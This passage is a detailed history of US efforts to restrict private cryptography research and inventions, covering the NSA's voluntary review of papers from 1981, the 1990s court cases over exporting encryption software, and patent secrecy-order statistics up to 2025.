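The subcommittee, part of the House Committee on Government Operations, held hearings on 28 February, 20 March and 21 August 1980. Richardson Preyer, a Democrat from North Carolina, chaired it. Besides Inman, Davida and Kahn, it heard from officials of the patent office and the Justice, Defense and Energy Departments, and from David Pelton Moore, the inventor of the rubber-bound explosive.

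H. Miles Foy of the Office of Legal Counsel said that a properly drafted criminal law could forbid private individuals to disclose defense information if the danger was great enough. Without such a law, the government could ask a court to stop a gravely dangerous disclosure or to enforce a secrecy agreement. But Foy said it "may have no remedy at all" against a person who had signed no agreement and whose disclosure posed no extraordinary danger.

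Foy would not say whether the Invention Secrecy Act was constitutional. He explained that the Justice Department avoided giving public opinions on laws it had to enforce, and that it had never prosecuted anyone for breaking a secrecy order. Harmon's reasoning seems to apply to the Act, which also lets officials ban speech under a vague standard without going to court. The government could answer that inventors choose to apply for patents and can claim compensation, though an inventor who withdraws the application is still bound by the order.

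In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, which it approved in December 1980, the committee concluded that patent secrecy was "heavily weighted against private inventors." They could publish without owning their ideas, or seek a patent and risk having the government suppress them. The committee asked Congress to:

- explain why peacetime secrecy was justified at all;
- replace the "detrimental" standard with one that required demonstrable damage to national defense;
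- make agency heads request orders personally, or allow someone to review and cancel the requests;
- consider letting the patent commissioner refuse a request;
- define the government's "property interest" in an invention and strengthen the right to compensation.

It also wanted the patent office to report annually to Congress on its secrecy orders. But it did not propose that a court approve each order, although Inman had accepted that safeguard for new controls on publication.

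On cryptography, the committee found that the NSA's attempts to restrict private work raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity." It found no law that gave the agency control over research and no evidence that private cryptographic ideas were secret from the moment of their creation. It called export rules on technical data "a vague but constant threat" to researchers. It recommended that the State Department rewrite ITAR to meet Harmon's objections and explain why DES, a standard for civilian use, was on a list of munitions. It urged the National Science Foundation to keep the NSA from citing national security to interfere in its cryptography grants, and told the NSA to stop asking authors to withhold papers without saying why.

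The committee said more about the NSA's methods and legal authority than about the harm Inman feared. It admitted that it could not compare the agency's secret knowledge with what outside researchers knew. Inman had suggested that the House intelligence committee, which had access to secrets, could judge the danger. He said that committee had already seen documented cases in which publication in the United States had caused the government to lose vital information.

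A bill introduced in May 1980 would have let the Secretary of Defense forbid anyone to publish specified information about items on the Munitions List, which included cryptographic devices. That December, Representative Paul McCloskey of California introduced a bill that would instead have narrowed the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. Neither bill passed before the session ended in January 1981. Preyer had lost his seat in the November election, so the subcommittee lost its chairman just as the report came out.

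Congress did not carry out the committee's main recommendations for the Invention Secrecy Act, which still has the "detrimental" standard and gives the patent commissioner no power to refuse an agency's request for a secrecy order. Congress also gave the NSA no new power over publication, so Inman was left with the voluntary approach, which a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel had been discussing since March 1980.

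## Voluntary review of cryptography papers, 1980–1989

In 1981 the NSA and most of the academics it had been talking to agreed on a voluntary review system. The agency could ask to see a cryptography paper before publication and ask the author to change or withhold it, but the author could refuse. Some researchers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) had to accept stricter terms, which gave the government sixty days to decide whether their results were secret.

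### The study group

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Bobby Inman's request, with NSF funding. According to Wallerstein, the nine members were university administrators, mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, and the NSA's general counsel. They included George Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders. The group had to find a way to satisfy the NSA without unduly hampering research or weakening First Amendment rights. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), Pierce thought this might be impossible.

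The group did not seek security clearances for its members, so the NSA could not show them the secret evidence behind its fears. The members at first did not want national security to limit the options they considered, but they eventually accepted, as a working hypothesis, that some restraint was necessary.

The NSA told the group that ITAR already let the government restrict cryptography papers before publication, though the members also learned that the Justice Department doubted this. The agency wanted a new law instead and offered two versions, one requiring review before publication and the other relying on criminal penalties afterwards. Both applied to a core of cryptologic information that the NSA did not define, and to publications "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security." Both mentioned some form of judicial review, but Pierce thought either one would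 have made it a crime to publish an article on cryptography without an NSA license. In his 1979 speech, Inman had said that the government should need a court's approval to restrict a publication.

The group rejected the new law and the use of ITAR. It could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

Pierce showed that earlier voluntary systems had a mixed record. In the First World War the government asked reporters to censor themselves, but publications outside the system printed what the others withheld. In 1954 the Commerce Department set up an office to persuade businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, with little success. The press generally complied in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the types of military information not to print. People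 may cooperate more when they know exactly what to withhold, although the war surely helped too. The NSA could not easily be so specific, because a precise list of dangerous ideas would have shown foreign governments what to look for.

Eight of the nine members approved the voluntary plan, and the group issued its report in February 1981. Davida voted against it.

### How the review worked

The group proposed a trial, which later accounts describe as a two-year experiment:

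1. The NSA consults the technical societies, decides which areas of research to cover, and invites authors in those areas to send in their papers.
2. An author who is willing sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA reads it promptly. The plan set no limit in days.
4. The NSA returns the manuscript. It may propose changes, deletions or a delay in publication, and it explains its reasons "to the extent feasible."
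5. An author who disagrees can ask a committee of five to review the matter. The NSA's director appoints two of its members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
6. The author and the journal decide what to publish. Neither has to comply with the NSA's proposals, or take part at all.

Cipher Deavours of *Cryptologia* had waited about three months for the NSA's answer, a barely explained request not to publish. Under these rules, he could have expected a quicker answer with reasons, and he could have appealed to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were in the minority. But the NSA could still have asked him not to publish, with as little explanation, if it considered its reasons secret.

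The plan had no penalty for refusing, but it did not protect an author from the government's other powers. The patent office could still put a secrecy order on a patent application, and the State Department still claimed control over some algorithms under ITAR. Pierce pointed out that the plan did not bind the NSA either. Lincoln Faurer, who succeeded Inman as director, explained the agency's procedures to the American Mathematical Society in April 1982.

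The NSA also had doubts about voluntary review. It worried about the precedent, and it disliked reviewing papers while journals were considering them, because editors and referees already had copies. Above all, it feared that what Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would get through the review. The agency expected this danger to grow as private companies drew more researchers into the field.

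### Davida's dissent

Davida wrote a minority report against any restraints on non-government research in cryptography. He argued, as he had before Congress, that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

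The majority's plan partly answered his first objection. A law restricting publication has to define what people may not publish, and an author who misjudges the definition can go to prison. Under voluntary review, a bad definition would only lead the NSA to make requests that authors could refuse.

The plan offered no such protection against a later change in the law. The journalist James Bamford wrote in 1982 that the NSA had threatened to enforce stricter laws if researchers did not cooperate. Pierce argued that the voluntary system had failed and that Congress should therefore require by law a limited review of cryptography papers. This was close to the argument Davida had predicted, though Pierce made it in a law journal and not for the NSA. Davida had also expected the argument to lead to such a law, but Congress did not pass one in the 1980s.

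### How many authors took part

By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the plan. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce, quoting Bamford, wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. That seems exaggerated, because the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in about a year and a half would be roughly a third of the total. But many of them may have come from a few places such as MIT, which routinely sent the NSA all its results in cryptography.

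Some academics still opposed the review. In 1982 a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors protested against it and other government restrictions. In August 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). She did not explain what happened to the other 7 percent. The two papers from 1982 were about 4 percent of the total at that time. Markoff wrote that many universities and corporate research departments cooperated, but some mathematicians refused because they thought the system threatened the free exchange of ideas.

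Later accounts are favorable. The ACM, the professional society for computer scientists, reported in 1994 that some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request and that the agency had suggested "minor" changes to others, but that such requests were few. It found no long-term chilling effect on research. Diffie and Landau (2007), in *Privacy on the Line*, also judged the experiment a success. The National Research Council agreed with both in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The three accounts are not independent, however, because Susan Landau co-wrote both the ACM report and the book, and the council cited the ACM report as its source.

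Research that nobody did is also hard to count. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for cryptography because he feared the NSA would control his funding and his work.

### The dispute over Adleman's grant

In the spring of 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, asked NSF to fund research that included cryptography. NSF sent the proposal to the NSA under the agencies' 1977 arrangement. In July and August, NSF received letters from Inman about this proposal and another by Ronald Rivest. The NSA had concluded that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact it about funding.

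Adleman did not want the NSA's money, because the agency would have the right to review his work and might classify the results. But NSF normally did not pay for research that another agency would support, and it declined to fund the cryptographic part. The *New York Times* reported the dispute on its front page on 27 August. Landau quotes the headline in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*: "Science Agency Blocks Funds to Aid Research on Computer Coding."

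According to the National Research Council, the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The council notes that people disagree about how much this was a power struggle between the NSA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 1978, NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, had earlier proposed that the NSA start a small unclassified research program alongside NSF's. But if the NSA had funded all such research, academics would have had no alternative to its terms.

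The White House decided that both NSF and the NSA would fund cryptography research. NSF would tell applicants about the NSA's grants but would not make them accept one, as Diffie and Landau explain. The NSA made its first unclassified research award in fiscal year 1982.

NSF approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980. It told him that it did not expect basic research to be classified "except in very rare instances," but it added conditions that were stricter than voluntary review:

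| | Voluntary review | Adleman's NSF grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher had to submit | Nothing | Any results that might need classification |
| Who received them | The NSA | NSF, which passed them to an agency with the power to classify |
| Time limit | None, but the NSA was to be prompt | Sixty days |
| Publication during the review | Allowed | Forbidden until the review ended or the sixty days ran out |
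| If the government objected | The author decided | If the results were classified, the researcher had to help secure all related notes and papers |

MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that these terms conflicted with its own policy on cryptography research and were unnecessary because it already sent its results to the NSA. MIT and NSF agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after the NSA's objection.

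In April 1982 President Reagan signed a new order on classified information. Under it, grantees of NSF and other agencies that could not classify information had to protect any results they believed needed classification. Wallerstein observed that this left the first judgment to the researcher. A researcher without a clearance was badly placed to make it, as Martin Hellman had found when he tried to avoid areas the NSA considered sensitive.

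### From cryptography to the rest of science

Inman became deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency in 1981. In January 1982 he told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in other fields should also practice voluntary restraint, or the government might impose restrictions on them. These fields included computers, lasers and crop forecasts. He suggested that reviewers consider possible harm to national security before a project began and again before its results were published. At the time, the Reagan administration was alarmed by how much American technology the Soviet Union was acquiring.

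The government was already using its existing powers in some of these fields. In August 1982 officials threatened to enforce ITAR against an international symposium on optical engineering in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers.

A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security* that autumn. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology, but found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It concluded, in the National Research Council's summary, that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and weaken American technology so much that national security would suffer. The panel recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology passed four tests:

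- It is developing rapidly, and basic science leads to applications within a short time.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and the research concerns production methods.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

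For the few unclassified projects that passed all four tests, the panel thought a government contract could require researchers to send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have sixty days to ask for changes but could not insist on them. These terms resembled the cryptographers' voluntary review, except that researchers under contract would have to submit their papers.

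Cryptography probably passed the first test, if Davida was right about how quickly theory could be turned into a machine. The fourth test was harder to pass, because European firms also sold cipher machines and people around the world had asked for the RSA report.

The panel published Wallerstein's study of the cryptography dispute as an appendix to its report. He left open whether voluntary review could work in other fields, but listed three features of cryptography that other sciences lacked. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its staff could judge a paper's importance. Few papers caused a problem. In a field with thousands of authors, officials would have to read far more papers and would often understand them less well.

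### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. It concerns fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly among scientists. The definition excludes proprietary research, as well as industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

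The directive states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities, colleges and laboratories, the government must classify the results. Before awarding a grant or contract, each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate, and it must review its awards periodically. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

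Under this rule, an official who thought a project was sensitive but did not want to classify it could no longer add a clause giving the agency control over publication. Adleman's conditions fit the directive poorly because they left classification to be decided after he had results. Voluntary review could continue because authors could refuse the agency's requests, so the requests did not count as restrictions.

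However, the exception for statutes is large. It covers the Invention Secrecy Act, the Atomic Energy Act, and the Arms Export Control Act, on which ITAR is based. Davida's work in 1977 was federally funded university research, the kind the directive protects, but if he had applied for his patent in 1986, the patent office could still have imposed a secrecy order.

The ban on restrictions also covers only government-funded research. It does not stop a company from keeping its employees' work secret for its own reasons.

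### Ralph Merkle's paper at Xerox

In 1989, Ralph Merkle, who had worked on public-key cryptography with Hellman, was employed by Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. He wanted to publish his paper "A Software Encryption Function" in a journal.

IBM had designed DES for special chips. Merkle estimated that on an ordinary computer DES ran five to ten times slower than an equally secure method designed for software. His paper described two such methods, Khufu and Khafre, and reported speeds of 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation.

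Khufu splits a 64-bit block into two halves. The last eight bits of the left half select one of 256 entries in a table. Khufu combines that entry with the right half by the rule Davida's device used, in which equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. It then rotates the left half and swaps the halves.

A miniature version has four-bit halves and a table of four entries, numbered 0 to 3. Suppose the left half is 0110 and the right half is 1011. The left half ends in 10, which is 2 in binary, so the program looks up entry 2. If that entry is 0111, adding it to the right half without carrying gives 1100. Rotating the left half by two places gives 1001. The halves are then swapped, becoming 1100 and 1001, and the next round begins.

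Merkle expected most users to run 16, 24 or 32 rounds. The program computes its tables from the user's secret key, so an eavesdropper does not know what they contain. The key can be up to 512 bits long, compared with 56 for DES.

The NSA had an obvious reason to dislike Merkle's paper, since anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program for free. The paper also discussed how to design lookup tables like those in DES. The design criteria for the DES tables were secret, and Merkle argued that it would be better to publish such criteria.

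Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and told the company it would rather not see it published. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. Xerox also said it had shown the paper to government officials while seeking a license to export a computer program. If the paper reached the NSA as part of that request, the voluntary review program might have had no record of it, so both Xerox and the NSA could be right.

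Merkle telephoned John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, on 13 July to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, wrote that he had heard secondhand that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, denied that the NSA had put any pressure on the company and called the matter a business decision. Even without a threat, a company that sells to the NSA has a reason to do what the agency prefers. The voluntary plan let authors refuse the NSA's requests, but Merkle could not use that right because his employer decided what he published.

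Xerox had distributed the paper for months without conditions, and one of Merkle's reviewers had already passed Gilmore a copy. Gilmore posted the text on Usenet, a network for messages and programs that reached more than 8,000 sites around the world, and offered printed copies for $10 each. He argued that ITAR's exemption for published information applied because he had published the paper in the United States before sending it abroad. Given the State Department's 1980 statement on domestic publication, his argument was hard to fault.

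Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue him. Merkle had not asked him to release the paper and wrote to the network's sites that he disagreed with the decision. The paper later appeared in print as *Fast Software Encryption Functions*.

Davida, still critical of the NSA, told Markoff that the agency had "bullied the academic community." He also thought it had kept an American encryption industry from developing. He said the United States led the world in cryptography research, "but we have no products."

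The voluntary system continued after the episode. In 1996 the National Research Council reported that it was still in effect, about fifteen years after it began as a two-year trial.

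## Export controls on encryption software and the court cases that followed, 1990–2000

When John Gilmore posted Merkle's paper in 1989, he could argue that ITAR did not cover published information. The government did not accept that argument for encryption programs. During the 1990s it used export rules mainly to control these programs, and three Americans sued for the right to publish theirs.

### From papers to programs

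The State Department revised ITAR in December 1984, after consulting the Justice Department on at least two drafts. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) reviewed one of them that July. The revised rules used the narrow reading of "technical data" from the *Edler* case. ITAR still exempted published technical data, which it called "public domain," and by the early 1990s the exemption also covered fundamental research at American universities.

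The export rules exempted public technical data, so a professor could publish the mathematics of a new cipher. But the Munitions List named cryptographic software separately from technical data, alongside cipher machines. The government treated an encryption program as a device that needed an export license, even if the program was already public.

Diffie and Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the government turned to export controls after failing to get legal control over research. The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and producing a separate, stronger version for customers at home was expensive. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for certain products with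 keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, and a 56-bit DES key was 65,536 times harder to find.

Philip Zimmermann's e-mail encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used much longer keys. After the program appeared on the internet, a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text programmers write, as a book in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the book.

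### Karn's book and disk

Philip Karn, a network engineer at Qualcomm acting on his own, tested the distinction between print and software. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether ITAR covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contained source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article." It rejected his final appeal in June 1995.

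Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Richey found that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the classification except on constitutional grounds. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. He then applied a test from a 1968 case about burning draft cards. Courts use this test when the government restricts expression for reasons unrelated to the ideas expressed. The restriction must be within the government's powers, serve an important interest and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

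Richey upheld the rules because he thought the government was worried about what foreigners could do with the disk, not about any opinion it contained. Karn argued that the ciphers were already available abroad, or were weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey replied that the court "will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision." He also found it rational to treat the book differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. This obstacle was small, because once one person abroad had typed in the code, everyone else could copy it. Karn (2000) used the slogan "Only Americans Can Type!" to mock the policy in *The Applied Cryptography Case*.

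Karn appealed, and in January 1997 the D.C. Circuit returned the case, *Karn v. Department of State*, to the district court without ruling on the constitutional questions, because the Commerce Department had just taken over regulation of most encryption exports. Commerce also kept the disk under export control. In February 1999 a new judge agreed to hear evidence, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. Karn, who wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted," let the court dismiss the case as moot.

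### The transfer to the Commerce Department

President Clinton ordered the transfer on 15 November 1996. In a memorandum, Clinton (1996) explained that people increasingly used encryption for legitimate private purposes and that the market for it mattered to the American economy. Encryption made specifically for military use stayed under ITAR.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration set out the new rules in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). Commerce normally let people export software without a license if it was publicly available or came from fundamental research, but it denied both exemptions to encryption software. Posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the person took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed source code needed no license, although the bureau reserved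 the right to control code printed in a form that a computer could scan.

The bureau wrote that it controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information," not because of any ideas it conveyed. Richey had accepted much the same reasoning in March, so the bureau was probably preparing for more lawsuits. Clinton also exempted encryption from the usual review of whether foreign companies already sold similar products. He said the government could not discuss that question in public or in court without revealing secrets.

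For two years, the new rules let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to work on "key recovery," a feature that lets officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge.

### Bernstein's Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns an input into an output of fixed size, from which nobody can practically recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build a cipher from a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to demonstrate this.

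In a simplified example, the hash function squares a number, divides by 26 and keeps the remainder, and the secret key is 5. For the first letter of a message, the sender adds 1 to the key and hashes 6. The square, 36, leaves a remainder of 10, so she moves the letter ten places along the alphabet, and C becomes M. For the second letter she hashes 7, and so on. The receiver has the same key, so he can calculate the same numbers and move the letters back. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

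Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his work. It said he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper. In its 1978 opinion, the Justice Department had called this kind of requirement unconstitutional. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and that June the State Department dropped its claim that the paper needed a license.

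In April 1996, less than a month after Richey's decision in Washington, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that source code was speech. In December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce rules in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

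On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, upheld the district court's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

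She found two main faults with the licensing system. First, officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. Second, the system lacked at least two of the three safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman*. Officials had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

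Fletcher called the holding narrow. It did not treat all software as expression, and it left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code to use it, not to read it. But he accepted that Bernstein might win a challenge limited to his own academic work.

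The decision stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 a majority of the court's eligible active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules first, and the case went back to Patel in April 2000.

Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reproduces his account of an October 2002 hearing, where a government lawyer said officials did not want researchers at conferences to send an e-mail every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003. She wrote that Bernstein could return to court if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement."

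### Junger's website

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law. He wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that export controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but he would need a license to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

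A trial judge ruled in 1998 that encryption source code was too functional to deserve First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

The court wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural." The evidence did not settle whether national security outweighed free speech in this case, so the court did not rule that Junger could post his programs without a license. It told the trial judge to consider his challenge again under the new export rules. Unlike the opinion in Bernstein's case, this one remained in force.

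### The relaxation of January 2000

The White House announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January. People could now post publicly available source code without a license or a review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a license unless the product counted as "retail," and the embargoes on seven countries remained.

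| | ITAR, 1994 | Commerce rules, December 1996 | Commerce rules, January 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code in a printed book | No license for *Applied Cryptography* | No license | No license |
| The same code on a public website | License | License | Notice to the government |
| Commercial program with a 56-bit key | License | Review, plus a promise to work on key recovery | Review |
| Commercial program with a 128-bit key | License | License, unless it had key recovery | Review, plus a license for some sales to governments |

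The lawsuits probably influenced the treatment of source code. The White House announced the change four months after Bernstein won in the appeals court, and the new rule allowed the kind of publication all three men wanted. Diffie and Landau believe the government feared that the Supreme Court would strike down its controls. But the bureau said it was taking account of "open source" software development, in which programmers share their code freely, and it did not mention the lawsuits. The cases do not explain why the government let companies sell much stronger products.

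Pressure from industry better explains why the White House loosened the export controls. In 1999 a bill to loosen them had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to a vote when the White House announced that it would loosen them itself. By acting first, the administration kept the power to tighten the rules again without going to Congress. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. This account comes from Diffie and Landau, who both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, but the sequence of events supports it.

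The availability of foreign encryption also contributed to the relaxation of American controls, although Clinton had refused to consider it in 1996. In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to keep limiting mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. European support for these limits weakened after a 1999 report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. In June 2000 the European Union announced an end to controls on trade among its members and with close partners. The White House matched the change within weeks, so foreign competition clearly drove that second relaxation. Its role in the January rule is less certain because the Europeans had not yet acted.

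The NSA kept some of what it wanted. Diffie and Landau note in their book that foreign armed forces usually preferred their own algorithms to standard commercial ones, and that selling customized equipment to governments still required a slow approval process.

### What the courts left undecided

None of the three cases reached the Supreme Court, and the appeals courts left several questions open:

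- **Licenses for source code.** The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the government can require a license to publish it. The Ninth Circuit had struck down such a requirement, but its withdrawn opinion is not a precedent.
- **A better licensing system.** Neither court decided whether clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge would make licensing constitutional.
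- **Object code.** Fletcher expressed no opinion on programs in the form that computers run, and the Sixth Circuit's holding concerned only source code.
- **Proof of harm.** In Bernstein's case the government did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country. Richey refused to weigh the danger, and the Sixth Circuit left the question to the trial judge.
- **Scientific papers.** The State Department gave up its claim to Bernstein's paper before any court had ruled on it. Karn also challenged ITAR's rules on technical data, but Richey held that he could not, because the government had not applied them to him.

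The freedom to publish technical findings without an export license therefore still depends partly on exemptions that officials can rewrite. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions of "public domain" and of the results of fundamental research. A year later the department deferred those definitions to a separate proposal, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2016).

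## Secrecy orders since 1979: how many, against whom, and in court

In the software cases of the 1990s, judges considered whether export rules violated the First Amendment, but no judge has considered that question for the Invention Secrecy Act. Defense agencies still use the Act. At the end of September 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, about twice as many as agencies had renewed in March 1979.

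### How many orders, and on whose inventions

FAS obtains the patent office's yearly totals under the Freedom of Information Act and publishes those for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The less official 2025 figures come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney who did not name his source. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
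|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | At least 72 | Unknown | 18 |

According to FAS, 5,909 secrecy orders were in force in 1993. The total had fallen to 4,915 by 2005 (Aftergood, 2006, *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy*) and has climbed fairly steadily since. In 2023 it passed the 6,149 orders in force at the end of 1958. The total grows because agencies rarely drop an order. From 2020 to 2024 they obtained 674 new orders and dropped 81, even though they are supposed to reconsider every order each year.

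Few patent applications result in a secrecy order. Squires (2026), the director of the patent office, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. The office therefore issued about one order for every 1,300 applications in 2024, compared with one for every 440 in 1979. In 2025 it issued one John Doe order for every 26,000 applications.

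New orders jumped to 356 in 2024, mainly because the navy's rose from 55 to 168 and the air force's from 43 to 113. The figures come without an explanation. Some people who follow the patent office closely seem to have missed the change. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) describes a court filing by the union that puts the number at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 but not 2024. According to the filing, 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do the screening and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The union had a reason to make the task look small, because it was trying to show that the office does hardly any national security work.

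The NSA now makes little use of the Act. In the ten years from 2015, it sponsored nine of 1,195 new orders, while the navy sponsored almost half. The figures for 2015 to 2019 come from an earlier edition of the same FAS table.

Officials and lawyers often say that nearly all orders fall on government-backed work, which is probably true of the total, but private inventors have received a large share of the new orders in some years. They accounted for 21 of 139 in FAS (2013), 39 of 132 in FAS's figures for 2017, and about half in 2018, 2020 and 2021. The count of zero private inventors for 2024 looks doubtful, because the office issued 102 Type III orders for the Defense Department that year, and the department uses that type mainly for inventors without a security agreement. Perhaps all 102 went to people with some government connection, or the office changed how it counts.

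### What the orders cover

The patent office does not disclose the subjects of orders in force, so outsiders have to rely on old lists of the subjects that examiners refer for review and on the inventions that agencies eventually release.

The 1971 list, which included solar cells more than 20 percent efficient, is the latest American edition that the public can read in full. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, points out that it also named inflatable boats and rafts, noise devices for psychological warfare, and any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result or results," which could cover almost any new weapon. The 2009 edition has the same broad groups, such as vehicles and power supply, but the government redacted everything under them, so the public can't tell whether solar cells are still included. If they are, and the threshold has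 not changed, the list would cover ordinary rooftop panels.

Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few redactions. Britain and the United States have an agreement on secret patents, so Nestor presumes that their lists are much alike and doubts that American officials needed to hide so much. The British release also makes it harder to accept the usual defense of such redactions, which is that an adversary could combine many harmless details into a damaging picture.

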